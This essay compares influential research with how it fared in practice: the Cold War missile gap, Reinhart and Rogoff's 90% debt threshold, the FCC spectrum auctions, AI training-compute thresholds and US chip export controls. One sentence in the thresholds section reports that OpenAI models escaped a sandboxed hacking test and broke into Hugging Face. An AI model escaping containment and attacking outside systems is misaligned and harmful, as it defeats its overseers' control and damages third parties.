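In November 1957, a month after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, a panel of outside experts gave President Eisenhower a top-secret report on nuclear defence. The Gaither report, named after the panel's first leader, Rowan Gaither, warned that by 1959 the Soviet Union would probably have a significant force of intercontinental ballistic missiles, and that the United States would probably have neither a comparable force nor a way to detect a missile attack in time. Soviet missiles could then destroy the American bombers on the ground, leaving the United States unable to strike back.

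The panel wanted to raise the planned initial force of American ICBMs from 80 to 600 and to build fallout shelters for the whole population. Its full programme would have cost about $44 billion over five years, when the defence budget was $38 billion a year.

The panel admitted that the government had "too few solid facts" about Soviet capabilities, and its timetable of the threat put no number on the Soviet missiles. The intelligence agencies did supply numbers. According to the CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1970), an estimate of December 1957 indicated that the Soviets could have 500 operational ICBMs by some point between mid-1960 and mid-1961. The agencies later lowered their forecasts, but not nearly enough. Bird and Bird, in *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, a collection of CIA documents and histories, reprint a comparison of the estimate approved in February 1960 with the number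 of launchers the Soviets turned out to have:

| | Actual launchers | Air Force forecast | Most agencies' forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1960 | 4 | 35 | 35 |
| Mid-1961 | 4 | 185 | 140–200 |
| Mid-1962 | 38 | 385 | 250–350 |
| Mid-1963 | 91 | 640 | 350–450 |

The journalist Fred Kaplan, in a chapter that Bird and Bird include, traces the figure of 500 to an earlier scare about bombers. The Air Force had forecast about 500 Soviet intercontinental bombers, roughly the number it thought Moscow would need to hit its targets in the United States. CIA economists then noticed from the tail numbers of Soviet bombers that the factory was making them in batches of five, not ten, so the forecast was far too high. After Sputnik, the analysts dropped the bomber forecast but applied the same number to missiles. This let them keep believing that the Soviet Union wanted a huge force to attack the United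 States.

The analysts also estimated how many missiles Soviet factories could build, based on the factories' estimated floor space and the assumption that production would speed up as it does in American plants. They lacked evidence that the Soviets were deploying the missiles, but according to the CIA review, they refused to treat this as a sign that the Soviets weren't.

They were right that finding no launch sites proved nothing, but it should have counted as evidence that the Soviet force was small. Suppose American intelligence had only a 10% chance of noticing each site. If the Soviets had 200 launchers at 25 sites, it would have had about a 7% chance of missing every site, compared with a 90% chance if there was only one. Finding nothing would then be more than 12 times as likely with one site as with 25. The ratio would be lower if the Soviets hid all their sites in the same way,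 but it would still favour a small force.

Several people had reasons to prefer the high numbers. A large Soviet force justified a large American one, which meant more money for the Air Force. Thomas Lanphier, an executive at the company that made the American Atlas missile, told Senator Stuart Symington that the CIA was undercounting Soviet missile tests. Symington, a Democrat with presidential ambitions, repeated the charge to Eisenhower. When the CIA's director presented a lower forecast to the Senate in January 1960, Senator Lyndon Johnson demanded to know why the agencies had changed their "yardstick". John F. Kennedy made the missile gap part of his winning presidential campaign that year.

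Eisenhower's administration neither endorsed nor carried out the Gaither report's recommendations, apart from a slight rise in defence spending, according to the foreword to the report's congressional edition, *Deterrence and Survival in the Nuclear Age* (Joint Committee on Defense Production, 1976). Yet the committee's vice chairman, William Proxmire, ranked the report among the most influential documents in modern American strategic thinking. It spread the idea that the nuclear balance was unstable and needed constant management. Kennedy later obtained more money for many of the weapons the panel had wanted, but failed to get large sums for shelters. Judged by the number of recommendations adopted, the report would have scored low in 1958 and much higher a few years later, when the government knew there was no missile gap.

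Satellite photographs provided the decisive evidence. In August 1960 the first fully successful American spy satellite took more usable photographs of the Soviet Union than all 24 flights by U-2 spy planes. In the spring of 1961 Oleg Penkovsky, a Soviet colonel spying for the West, reported that Khrushchev was bluffing about his missiles. The intelligence agencies then cut their estimate to 10–25 launchers, in a document printed in the State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961). The Air Force dissented and put the number at about 50. The agencies now believed that the Soviets had decided in about 1958 to build only a few of their cumbersome first missiles and wait for a better model. With the new evidence, they forecast 75–125 launchers by mid-1963, and the Soviets had 91.

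Analysts could have found at least part of the fault earlier. A panel of advisers had expected 30 to 40 Soviet test launches by the summer of 1959, but there had been only 25. In April 1960 a working group finished reviewing about 95 suspected launch sites and could confirm only one, the test range. Roland Inlow, a CIA analyst, thought that a large programme would need up to 500,000 construction workers, and nobody had seen signs of them. British intelligence, with much the same raw information, made more accurate estimates of Soviet ICBMs.

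The US Army and Navy also came closer. In 1960 they expected the Soviets to have about 50 ICBMs by mid-1961, while the Air Force expected about 200. But 50 was still more than ten times too high, and both services had an interest in a low number, since a smaller missile threat left more money for other forces. The head of Navy intelligence had also refused for years to believe that the Soviets had tested an atomic bomb. Policymakers therefore had some reason to discount the Navy's forecast, even though it proved to be one of the better ones.

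Eisenhower found a better way to test the forecasts by checking the forecasters' record. He asked an aide what had happened to the bomber gap, learned how many assumptions it rested on, and became more confident in resisting the new alarm. Few outsiders could do the same. Analysts at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked for the Air Force, thought they were being careful when they tested their conclusions against a Soviet force of only 150 or 250 missiles. They saw only the Air Force's estimates and didn't know that other agencies expected 50.

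Some of the Gaither panel's advice was good even though there was no missile gap. Keeping bombers on alert protected them against Soviet bombers as well as missiles, and better intelligence eventually corrected the estimates. The estimators also had limited freedom to withhold numbers. Sherman Kent, who oversaw the estimates, explained in a note drafted in February 1961 that his colleagues would have preferred to give no numbers for deployed missiles, but that the threat was too important for them to refuse.

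### Reinhart and Rogoff on public debt

In *Growth in a Time of Debt*, Reinhart and Rogoff (2010) studied 20 advanced economies from 1946 to 2009 and sorted each country's years into four groups by public debt as a share of GDP. Growth averaged 4.1% a year when debt was below 30% of GDP, 2.8% in each of the two middle groups, and −0.1% when debt was above 90%. Median growth fell less and was about one percentage point lower above 90%, according to the paper's summary. They also reported results for a longer period starting in 1790.

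Politicians quickly took up Reinhart and Rogoff's paper. Herndon, Ash and Pollin (2013) report in *Does high public debt consistently stifle economic growth?* that the paper was the only evidence on debt and growth in Republican congressman Paul Ryan's 2013 budget plan, which the House of Representatives passed. Ryan called the evidence "conclusive". George Osborne, Britain's finance minister, cited the paper often. The blog post *The real problem with Rogoff-Reinhart* quotes Olli Rehn, the European Commission's leading economic official, on the "90 per cent rule".

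Governments had borrowed heavily during the financial crisis of 2007–09, and "Growth in a Time of Debt" gave those that wanted to cut spending a memorable threshold, debt of 90% of GDP. The paper probably wasn't why they wanted to cut spending. Osborne's party leader, David Cameron, had promised an "age of austerity" in April 2009, nine months before the first version appeared. People also cited the threshold without its qualifications. In August 2010 Reinhart and Rogoff wrote that they did not claim growth would be normal with debt at 89% of GDP and poor at 91%.

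Herndon and his colleagues tried to reproduce the averages from the data on Reinhart and Rogoff's website but couldn't, because the data did not show exactly which series and years the pair had used. Reinhart and Rogoff sent them the working spreadsheet in April 2013. Eleven days later, Herndon and his colleagues posted a critique that identified three main problems.

Reinhart and Rogoff's spreadsheet formula averaged rows 30 to 44 instead of rows 30 to 49, which left out Australia, Austria, Belgium, Canada and Denmark. The calculation also omitted the late 1940s for New Zealand and 1946–50 for Australia and Canada, years in which all three had high debt and mostly grew. Reinhart and Rogoff also averaged growth within each country before averaging across countries, so Britain's 19 years with debt above 90% of GDP counted no more than a single year in New Zealand.

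Herndon and colleagues calculated how each choice changed average growth for countries with debt above 90% of GDP:

| Calculation | Average growth |
|---|---|
| All the data, with every year counting equally | 2.2% |
| Spreadsheet error only | 1.9% |
| Missing years only | 1.9% |
| Equal weight for each country only | 1.9% |
| Spreadsheet error and missing years | 1.7% |
| Spreadsheet error and equal country weights | 1.4% |
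| Missing years and equal country weights | 0.3% |
| All three | 0.0% |
| All three, plus a copying error | −0.1% |

Each choice on its own lowers the average by only 0.3 points, but the missing years and the country weights together lower it by 1.9 points, mainly because of New Zealand. Without the late 1940s, New Zealand had just one year of high debt, 1951, when its economy shrank by 7.6%. A copying error then changed this figure to 7.9%. The spreadsheet error left only seven countries in the group, with average growth of 2.9%, 2.4%, 1.0%, 0.7%, −7.9%, 2.4% and −2.0%, for a group average of −0.1%. Putting New Zealand's missing years back raises its figure to 2.6% and the group's average to 1.4%.

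The spreadsheet error, which made the headlines, was a fairly small part of the problem. The weighting was a deliberate choice, and it can be defended because 19 consecutive years in one country don't provide 19 independent pieces of evidence, as Herndon and colleagues concede. But the weighting did harm because it let one bad year in a small country count for a seventh of the result.

Reinhart and Rogoff accepted the spreadsheet error in *Reinhart and Rogoff Respond to Criticism*, but called it a "regrettable slip" that did not significantly affect their central message. In May 2013 they published a step-by-step correction, *Errata*. Fixing the formula and some blank cells raised average growth at debt levels above 90% of GDP to 0.3%. Restoring New Zealand's missing years raised it to 1.0% or 2.0%, depending on which of two historical series they used for that country. They also complained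 that their critics had paid too little attention to the medians and to the longer period.

In Reinhart and Rogoff's published paper, average growth was 2.9 percentage points lower in countries with debt above 90% of GDP than in the group just below. Their own corrections reduced the difference to 1.5 or 0.4 points. Herndon and colleagues put it at 1.0, so the two sides were closer than their argument suggested. Growth was somewhat slower in countries with high debt, but it did not collapse at 90%. In the data going back to 1790, Herndon and colleagues found a larger drop between the two middle debt groups (0.7 points) than at the 90% line (0.4). These averages also can't show that debt slows growth, because recessions increase debt by cutting tax revenue and raising public spending.

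Policy documents continued to cite the paper. *The Risks Of Using Research-Based Evidence In Policymaking* (2023), a Social Science Space article by an analyst at Overton, counted 320 citations in policy documents from 94 sources in 23 countries, including some made after 2013. The article's example is an International Monetary Fund report on low-carbon policy that cites the paper but not the critique. The total includes any documents that cite the paper as a warning.

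The same article wrongly states that the paper "has since been retracted". The *American Economic Review* never retracted it, and the authors' errata correct the paper without withdrawing it. Anyone who checks citations by searching for retracted papers would therefore not find this one.

"Growth in a Time of Debt" (2010) reported average growth of −0.1% but median growth of 1.6% for countries with public debt above 90% of GDP. A gap that large suggests that a few extreme values pulled the average down, so a careful reader could have become suspicious when the paper came out. But critics couldn't find the faulty formula until they obtained the spreadsheet three years later.

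### The spectrum auctions

The Federal Communications Commission, which regulates American broadcasting and telephone services, used to give radio licences away. At first it held hearings to decide which applicant most deserved a licence. In 1959 the economist Ronald Coase proposed selling the licences instead, and one of the commissioners asked him whether it was all a big joke. In the 1980s the commission turned to lotteries, which attracted hundreds of thousands of applications, many from speculators. Congress authorised auctions in August 1993, largely to raise money.

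The FCC still had to decide how to sell thousands of related licences. A telephone company may want Los Angeles only if it can also get San Diego, so if the government sells the licences one at a time, the company has to guess what the second will cost before it bids on the first. Paul Milgrom and Robert Wilson, who advised the telephone company Pacific Bell, proposed selling many licences at once over a series of rounds. Preston McAfee, who advised another company, made a similar proposal. After each round, bidders could see the highest bid on every licence and switch to one that looked cheap. The auction ended only when nobody wanted to raise any bid. Milgrom and Wilson added an "activity rule", which limited how much a company could bid on later if it held back early.

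Auction theory supported part of this design. Bidders who don't know what a licence is worth fear that they will win only because they overestimated it, and seeing other companies' bids reduces that fear. But the theory didn't prove that the design would work for many licences whose values depended on each other. Charles Plott of Caltech tested small versions in a laboratory, with people bidding for real money. The designers could also learn from earlier sales. In 1981 a company auctioned the use of seven identical satellite channels one after another, and the prices ranged from $10.7 million to $14.4 million. In 1990 New Zealand followed auction theory and economists' advice by charging the winner the second-highest bid. But it set no minimum price and had few bidders, so one company that offered NZ$100,000 for a licence paid NZ$6.

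The economists who wrote the proposal worked for companies that wanted to buy licences, which was a good reason to distrust them. But rival companies had hired their own economists, and the economists criticised one another's designs in public filings. The FCC also had its own economists and an outside adviser, John McMillan.

The first auction, in July 1994, lasted five days and 47 rounds and sold ten national paging licences for $617 million. Five of the licences were practically identical, and each sold for $80 million. The designers had hoped for this result, because bidders who can switch freely should not pay more for one licence than for another just like it. Between December 1994 and March 1995 the FCC sold 99 larger licences for mobile telephone services for about $7 billion.

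Later auctions exposed some faults. In one that ended in 1996, the FCC let small companies pay in instalments, and they bid about $10 billion. The largest winner, NextWave, went bankrupt, and its licences were tied up in court for years. The main fault was the generous credit, which let companies keep the licences if their value rose and default if it fell. An economist could have predicted this. In another auction, some companies used the last digits of their bids to tell rivals which licences to leave alone. The FCC noticed the pattern in its records and later made bidders choose from a list of round amounts.

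One of the law's aims was to get licences to the companies that would use them best. High revenue doesn't prove that this happened, because nobody can observe what each licence was worth to each company. The designers' other predictions were easier to check, because the FCC recorded every bid, sold similar licences side by side and soon held another auction under revised rules.

### Access, motive and speed

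All three ideas suited the people who adopted them. The Air Force wanted more missiles, Osborne and Ryan wanted to cut spending, and Congress wanted revenue. Convenience therefore doesn't distinguish the success from the failures, but it does explain why some adopters had little interest in looking for faults.

The cases differed in whether people with a reason to look for faults could do so. Eisenhower's critics in the Senate could not examine the evidence for the missile estimates. The Army and Navy could, but they were outvoted in a process that outsiders didn't see. Opponents of austerity could read Reinhart and Rogoff's paper but not the spreadsheet behind it. In the auctions, companies with billions of dollars at stake could study the rules beforehand and the bids afterwards.

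Feedback also came at different speeds. Almost four years, and a presidential election, passed between the Gaither report and the estimate that ended belief in the missile gap. The debt paper went uncorrected for more than three years while governments were writing their budgets. The first spectrum auction produced prices within a week, early enough for the FCC to improve the rules before it sold more valuable licences.

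Influence did little to speed up the corrections. By 2013 politicians and journalists around the world had repeated the 90% figure, but that attention had not led anyone to the faulty formula. The critics found it within days of receiving the file.

Much AI strategy research is closer to the missile estimates than to the auctions, because some of the best evidence about AI systems is inside the companies that build them and many forecasts concern systems that don't exist yet. Researchers can still publish their calculations. An estimate such as Righetti's of the risk from bioterrorism is more useful to a sceptic who can change one assumption and see how the expected number of deaths changes.

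### Why famous failures give no failure rate

Two of these three influential ideas failed badly, but that isn't evidence of how often influential research fails. Historians and journalists write about the missile gap and the 90% rule because they went wrong in memorable ways. They rarely write about an adopted report that was right about an ordinary question. This problem differs from outcome bias, in which people judge a decision by how it turned out, because it affects which decisions they hear about.

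Suppose governments adopt the advice in 1,000 reports, of which 100 are wrong. If 20% of the wrong reports become famous but only 1% of the right ones do, there will be 20 famous failures and 9 famous successes. Someone who knows only the famous cases will conclude that 69% of adopted reports are wrong, when the true figure is 10%. If 300 of the reports were wrong, that person would conclude that 90% were. Adding more famous cases selected in the same way would not correct these overestimates.

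To calculate a real failure rate, researchers need a list made before anyone knew the results, such as every recommendation a ministry accepted in a given year. DellaVigna and colleagues did something similar for nudges by following up all 73 trials in their sample, including those that had found no effect.

Famous failures are also weak evidence about what causes failure. Secrecy alone probably doesn't explain the missile gap, because the same agencies worked under the same secrecy when they estimated how many medium-range missiles the Soviets had aimed at Europe and other nearby targets. That estimate, 250–300 launchers, remained essentially unchanged after new evidence arrived in 1961.

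## Training compute thresholds and chip export controls

Governments have taken up two ideas from AI governance research unusually quickly. Compute thresholds impose duties on anyone who trains an AI model with more than a set number of arithmetic operations. Chip export controls restrict sales of the processors that perform those operations. Both ideas rest on the claim that the amount of computation behind a model largely determines what it can do. Critics say that later developments have made both ideas outdated.

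Even if the critics are right, the research may not be to blame. The technology can change after publication, and lawmakers can drop provisions that a proposal needs to keep working. A mistake counts against the soundness of the research only if somebody could have noticed it at the time.

### Why regulators count operations

To train an AI model, a computer repeatedly runs data through it and adjusts its parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Training compute is the total number of operations this takes. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, illustrate the scale with Nvidia's A100 chip, which can perform 312 trillion operations a second, or about 1.9 × 10^20 in a week. Training a model with 10^26 operations would take 10,000 of these chips about a year, and longer in practice because chips rarely run at full speed.

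Heim and Koessler, who both worked at GovAI, argue that training compute is the best available measure for identifying which models regulators should examine. They rely mainly on scaling laws, which describe how a model's errors in predicting text fall by a predictable amount as developers use more compute. Models that make fewer such errors tend to be more capable. More capable models can do more harm if people misuse them, and more people will rely on them.

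Compute also has practical advantages. A developer can estimate it before training starts, when the model's abilities can't yet be tested. A cloud company can confirm how much computing power a customer used without learning how the customer's model works. Large training runs are expensive, so a high threshold doesn't affect universities and small companies. A developer who cuts compute to avoid the rules will generally get a weaker model.

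Heim and Koessler call compute a crude proxy for what a model can do and an even cruder one for its risks. They therefore argue that regulators should use a compute threshold only to choose which models to examine, and should base the required safeguards on tests of those models' capabilities. They also want regulators to update the threshold. Better algorithms are a reason to lower it, because they let developers build a dangerous model with less compute. But regulators should raise it if the models above it turn out to be harmless, or if cheaper computing brings in small developers who can't afford the paperwork.

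### Hooker's objections

Sara Hooker, who then led a research lab at the AI company Cohere, argued in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) that existing thresholds are "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". She pointed out that no government had justified choosing 10^25 or 10^26 over some other number. No model in use at the time exceeded 10^26, so the American threshold depended on a guess about models not yet built. Researchers have a poor record of predicting which abilities appear at which scale.

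She also argues that the link between compute and performance was already loosening. Cleaner data and better training methods let small models beat large ones, and a model can improve after training by using more compute to answer a question, which training compute doesn't measure. Governments had also left so much about how to count compute unspecified that developers could exploit the gaps.

Some of her evidence is weaker than it looks, because she compares models by their number of parameters. Compute depends on the amount of training data as well. For most language models it is roughly

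training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens of training data

where a token is a short piece of text. Meta trained Llama-3 8B, one of her small models, on about 15 trillion tokens, which works out at 7 × 10^23 operations. BLOOM, one of her large ones, has 22 times as many parameters but used only about 4 × 10^23. A small model that beats BLOOM may therefore have had more compute. Her other main example holds up better, since Falcon 180B lost to Llama-3 8B despite using about five times as many operations.

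Hooker recommends a threshold adjusted each year to catch a fixed percentage of new models, and an index that combines compute with several measures of performance. Heim and Koessler reply that her essay lacks nuance about what thresholds are for, but they agree with her on a good deal, and both sides expect a fixed number to go out of date. They differ mainly on whether a regulator should accept a poor signal before training instead of a better one afterwards. Hooker's index requires testing a finished model. Under her percentage threshold, a developer can't know when it starts training whether its model will be covered, because that depends on what rivals release that year.

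### One number in several laws

| Measure | Threshold | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 (October 2023) | 10^26 | President Trump revoked it in January 2025 |
| EU AI Act (in force from August 2024) | 10^25 | Duties for models above the threshold have applied since August 2025 |
| US AI Diffusion Framework (January 2025) | 10^26 | The Commerce Department abandoned it in May 2025 |
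| California's SB 53 (September 2025) | 10^26 | In force since January 2026, with annual reviews |

Heim and Koessler's paper can't have caused the first two of these measures, because it appeared in May 2024, after the executive order was issued and EU negotiators had settled on 10^25. Researchers had suggested thresholds before that, but Heim and Koessler describe the academic literature as scarce. Governments thus adopted the idea before anybody had published a full argument for it, so its adoption is weak evidence of the argument's quality.

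Repeated adoption is also weaker evidence than it seems. The Diffusion Framework and SB 53 used the number from the executive order, as did SB 1047, an earlier California bill. If the drafters copied it, three of the four measures in the table reflect a single, unexplained judgement about where to set the threshold. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that a high training threshold is common in American bills.

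Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024 partly because it covered only the most expensive models. He said this limit could give the public a false sense of security. A year later he signed SB 53, which had the same threshold but required much less of companies. Senator Scott Wiener's *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* (2025) says that the main provisions of SB 53 drew on recommendations from a group of experts Newsom had convened.

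California's SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations. Developers of frontier models must publish a report on each new one, and those with revenue above $500 million have further duties, according to the National Law Review. New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares with SB 53.

While drafting the bill, legislators removed much of what would have let California correct the compute threshold. An analysis for the California Assembly lists the changes. The bill no longer covered any model below the threshold. It also no longer let the attorney general adjust by regulation which developers it applied to, and instead required the Department of Technology to recommend changes to the legislature once a year. Legislators also dropped independent audits, which were due to start in 2030.

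The department's first recommendations are due by 1 January 2027 (State of California, *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*). The law directs the department to prefer definitions that are simple, that outsiders can verify and that developers can apply before training begins (California Department of Technology). Heim and Koessler attribute almost the same advantages to training compute. These criteria make it easier for the department to recommend a different compute threshold than to recommend a test of capabilities.

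Researchers had warned that a fixed threshold would cover more and more models. Kumar and Manning's *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025), from GovAI, forecasts 103 to 306 models above 10^25 operations by the end of 2028, and 45 to 148 above 10^26 (90% ranges). A threshold set at one tenth of the largest training run so far would instead cover about 14 to 16 new models a year. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, similarly concluded from its own projections that regulators would have to handle a large number of models or keep raising the threshold.

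### Anthropic's disclosure

On 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) that the company had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 operations. Some of these models set new records for capability. Kaplan was responding to a proposal from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, that AI companies agree on limits based on how well their models predict text.

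Sam McCandlish, another co-founder, added that outsiders had generally overestimated how much compute Claude models used, IT之家 reported in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Anthropic described the 10^26 FLOPs threshold as a starting point when it supported SB 53. Since June 2026 it has recommended 10^25, which McCandlish expects to affect Anthropic more than most of its rivals.

The disclosure could count against the correlation between compute and capability, against the choice of 10^26, or against using any fixed number.

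It only slightly weakens the correlation among models that developers build with the same methods at the same time. Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. In *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a LessWrong thread, Vladimir Nesov points out that a claim about "most" Claude models leaves room for the largest ones, such as Mythos and Fable, to have used more than 10^26 FLOP. If so, Anthropic's biggest training runs may still have produced its best models.

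The correlation is much weaker across years and companies, partly because of reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for doing them well. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 were almost equally good at predicting text after pretraining, the first stage, but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of capability. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 predicted text better than its o3 model but scored 137 against o3's 149. The tests weren't identical for every model, so small differences mean little, but a gap of 12 points is probably real.

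*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) reports that, in OpenAI's data, pretraining prediction errors have fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than they did from 2022 to 2025. OpenAI didn't publish the compute used to train these models, so larger training runs could explain some of the acceleration. But based on scaling laws, one would expect a slowdown.

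The disclosure is most damaging to the use of a fixed number. If algorithms become g times more efficient each year, a capability that takes C operations today will take this many after t years:

C / g^t

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated the gain at about sixfold a year. At that rate, a capability that took 10^26 operations when the executive order came out would take only about 5 × 10^23 three years later. Even at threefold a year, it would take about 4 × 10^24, still below the European threshold. Lowering California's threshold to 10^25 would postpone the problem by 15 months at the faster rate and 25 months at the slower one.

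How a compute threshold should change over time depends on its purpose. If the danger comes from a particular ability, such as helping someone make a pathogen, the threshold has to fall as algorithms improve. If it comes from abilities that no earlier model had, the law needs to cover only frontier models, and the threshold could rise as training runs grow. Heim and Koessler mention reasons to lower the threshold and reasons to raise it, but a single number can't serve both purposes for long.

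The 10^26 threshold was also a poor choice, judged by the models it now misses. It was easier to defend in 2023, when it was about five times the estimated compute of GPT-4, the leading model at the time, and the government wanted reports only on much larger models. Hooker's criticism that nobody had justified the threshold was fair then and still is.

Some gaps in California's law come from provisions other than its threshold. In July 2026 Hugging Face, which hosts open-source AI tools, discovered a break-in that OpenAI traced to its own models, which had escaped from a test of their hacking ability. McCandlish said that relying on the 10^26 threshold had left the incident unregulated. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* instead explains that companies have to report only incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm,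 and that the law excludes the kind of test OpenAI was running. If KQED is right, a threshold of 10^25 would not have made the break-in reportable.

### Who got thresholds wrong

Heim and Koessler's recommendation to count only pretraining compute has aged badly. They reasoned that later stages usually added about 1% more compute, and never more than 14%, in the large models they knew of. That was a reasonable reading of the evidence in 2024, before companies began spending heavily on reinforcement learning. But they also cited estimates that these later stages could improve a model as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in compute would. They should have worried more about this, because a regulator who counts operations would detect almost none of these gains.

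Legislators improved on the research by not following this advice. The EU AI Act's recitals include compute from later stages of training, and SB 53 counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. This doesn't affect Anthropic's disclosure, because its figures already include the later stages.

The technology changed in a direction researchers had foreseen. In 2024 CNAS, a Washington think tank, projected that better algorithms and cheaper hardware would cut the cost of training a model to a given level of capability about a thousandfold in five years. Heim and Koessler also expected the link between compute and risk to weaken, but they thought it might happen gradually, and they may have been wrong about the speed.

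Simplification did the most harm in California, which kept the compute filter but removed the official who could have adjusted it. In the EU, a poorly chosen threshold need not be permanent, because the European Commission can change it and can also designate a less compute-intensive model as a systemic risk. The Diffusion Framework departed from Heim and Koessler in another way. It required export licences for the parameters of some models largely because of the compute used to train them, although Heim and Koessler had warned against letting compute alone decide what restrictions a model needs.

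Legislators had a respectable reason to simplify, because a company can plan around a number in a statute, whereas an official with the power to change it can be unpredictable or give in to lobbying. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report led by Scott Singer, defends SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for better laws later, and treats which companies it should cover as one of the open questions.

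A state report in November 2026 proposed standards for all AI companies, independent testing and the power to order a shutdown in an emergency, as summarised in *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026). If "all" includes companies whose models fall below 10^26, California may soon rely less on the threshold. The governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, has promised to work on the proposals with the legislature from January, according to *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

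### Why the United States restricted chips

On 7 October 2022 the US Commerce Department began requiring licences to export the most powerful AI chips, and equipment for making advanced chips, to China. It said that China could use them to design weapons, plan military operations and monitor its citizens. Three weeks earlier Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, had said that the United States should no longer settle for staying a couple of generations ahead in some technologies and needed "as large of a lead as possible".

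The controls were feasible because a few companies dominated the supply chain. Nvidia designed most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactured them, and the Dutch company ASML was the only maker of the machines that print the finest circuits. Saif Khan had described these bottlenecks in briefs for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Georgetown University think tank, before he joined the White House staff. As with the researchers who joined Britain's AI taskforce, his White House job doesn't prove that his briefs led to the controls.

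Khan had argued that restricting chipmaking equipment would keep China dependent on chips from the United States and its allies. The October rules also restricted the best chips, so China could neither make nor buy them. This gave the United States an immediate advantage but also gave Chinese companies a stronger reason to buy from Huawei.

Anyone who thinks the chip export controls are correct has to accept that Chinese AI is limited by compute, that China can't get enough compute some other way, and that slowing Chinese AI is worth the lost sales and the encouragement to Chinese chipmakers. Measurement can't settle the last claim, because it depends on how dangerous one thinks Chinese AI is.

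### Four years of revisions

The original rule covered a chip only if it exceeded limits on both its processing speed and how fast it exchanged data with other chips. Nvidia quickly designed the A800 and the H800, which exchanged data more slowly but performed AI calculations just as fast, and sold them to China legally. In October 2023 the Commerce Department closed this gap by dropping the data exchange criterion.

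Nvidia then designed the H20, which has about 15% of the processing speed of its H100 but can read its memory faster. This made it poor for training models but good for running them. The difference mattered more after September 2024, when OpenAI introduced models that reason at length before answering and so do much of their computation after training.

The Trump administration required licences for the H20 in April 2025 and allowed sales again in July. In December it announced that Nvidia could sell China the much faster H200 if the government received 25% of the revenue, and in January 2026 the Commerce Department began considering H200 licences case by case. By then chip export controls were quite different from the policy of 2022, so any assessment of whether they worked needs to specify which version it covers.

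### Chinese models as evidence for both sides

In December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek released V3, a model that competed with the best American ones. The company reported that the final training run had taken 2.8 million chip-hours on H800s, worth about $5.6 million at rental prices. The size of the model and its training data imply roughly 3 × 10^24 operations, well below both the American and European thresholds. A month later DeepSeek released R1, which came close to OpenAI's o1 in mathematics and coding, and Nvidia lost almost $600 billion of its market value in a day.

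Opponents of the export controls took DeepSeek as proof that the controls had failed, or had even forced Chinese engineers to become more efficient. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, called the controls a failure in May 2025. He said Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95% to 50% while Chinese rivals grew. Nvidia did lose sales, but Huang has an obvious interest in calling the controls a failure.

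Supporters of the controls replied that DeepSeek had trained V3 on chips that the 2022 rule had failed to stop. The $5.6 million figure also left out salaries, failed experiments and the purchase of the chips. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that V3 cost roughly what one would expect from the steady fall in training costs. Anthropic favours strict controls and competes with DeepSeek, so he isn't neutral either. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, had said in 2024 that the ban on advanced chips was his company's problem and that money never had been.

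An efficient Chinese model is weak evidence about whether chip export controls work. Effective controls leave Chinese companies short of chips, so they have to use fewer, but talented engineers may produce an efficient model even if chips get past the controls. Someone who thinks such a model is 60% likely if the controls work and 50% likely if they don't should hardly change their mind when it appears.

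The length of China's lag is a little more informative. By Epoch AI's index of capability, the best Chinese models trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months between 2023 and the end of 2025. If both countries have access to the same algorithms, a company with less compute will reach a given capability after this many years:

delay = log(compute ratio) / log(yearly gain in efficiency)

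A follower with a tenth of the leader's compute would be 25 months behind if efficiency improves threefold a year and 15 months behind if it improves sixfold. At the faster rate, a seven-month delay corresponds to about a third of the compute. Chinese companies may have had that much, or they may have had less and made up for it by copying methods from American models. The formula probably overstates the delay because it assumes that the follower's compute doesn't grow while the follower catches up.

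By this reasoning, the same shortage of chips gives the United States less time as algorithms improve faster, so the controls can lose value even if the number of chips reaching China does not change. Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown had described this effect in a 2023 paper on compute efficiency. They also noted that the leader can use the same improvements to move further ahead, so a follower who reaches the leader's capability from a year earlier has not necessarily closed the gap.

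### Rented chips

The 2022 rules governed where chips went, but not who used them. A Chinese company could legally rent time on Nvidia chips in Malaysia, for example. Officials knew about this gap by October 2023. That month the Commerce Department asked the public for advice on cloud computing that gives Chinese companies access to restricted chips, but it took another three years to act.

The new rule took effect on 19 November 2026. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, it requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. Unnamed sources told *The Business Times* that Moonshot, one of China's leading AI companies, expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses this computing power entirely. Moonshot could be exaggerating in the hope of winning an exemption. But Chinese companies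 would have little reason to rent chips abroad if they had enough at home.

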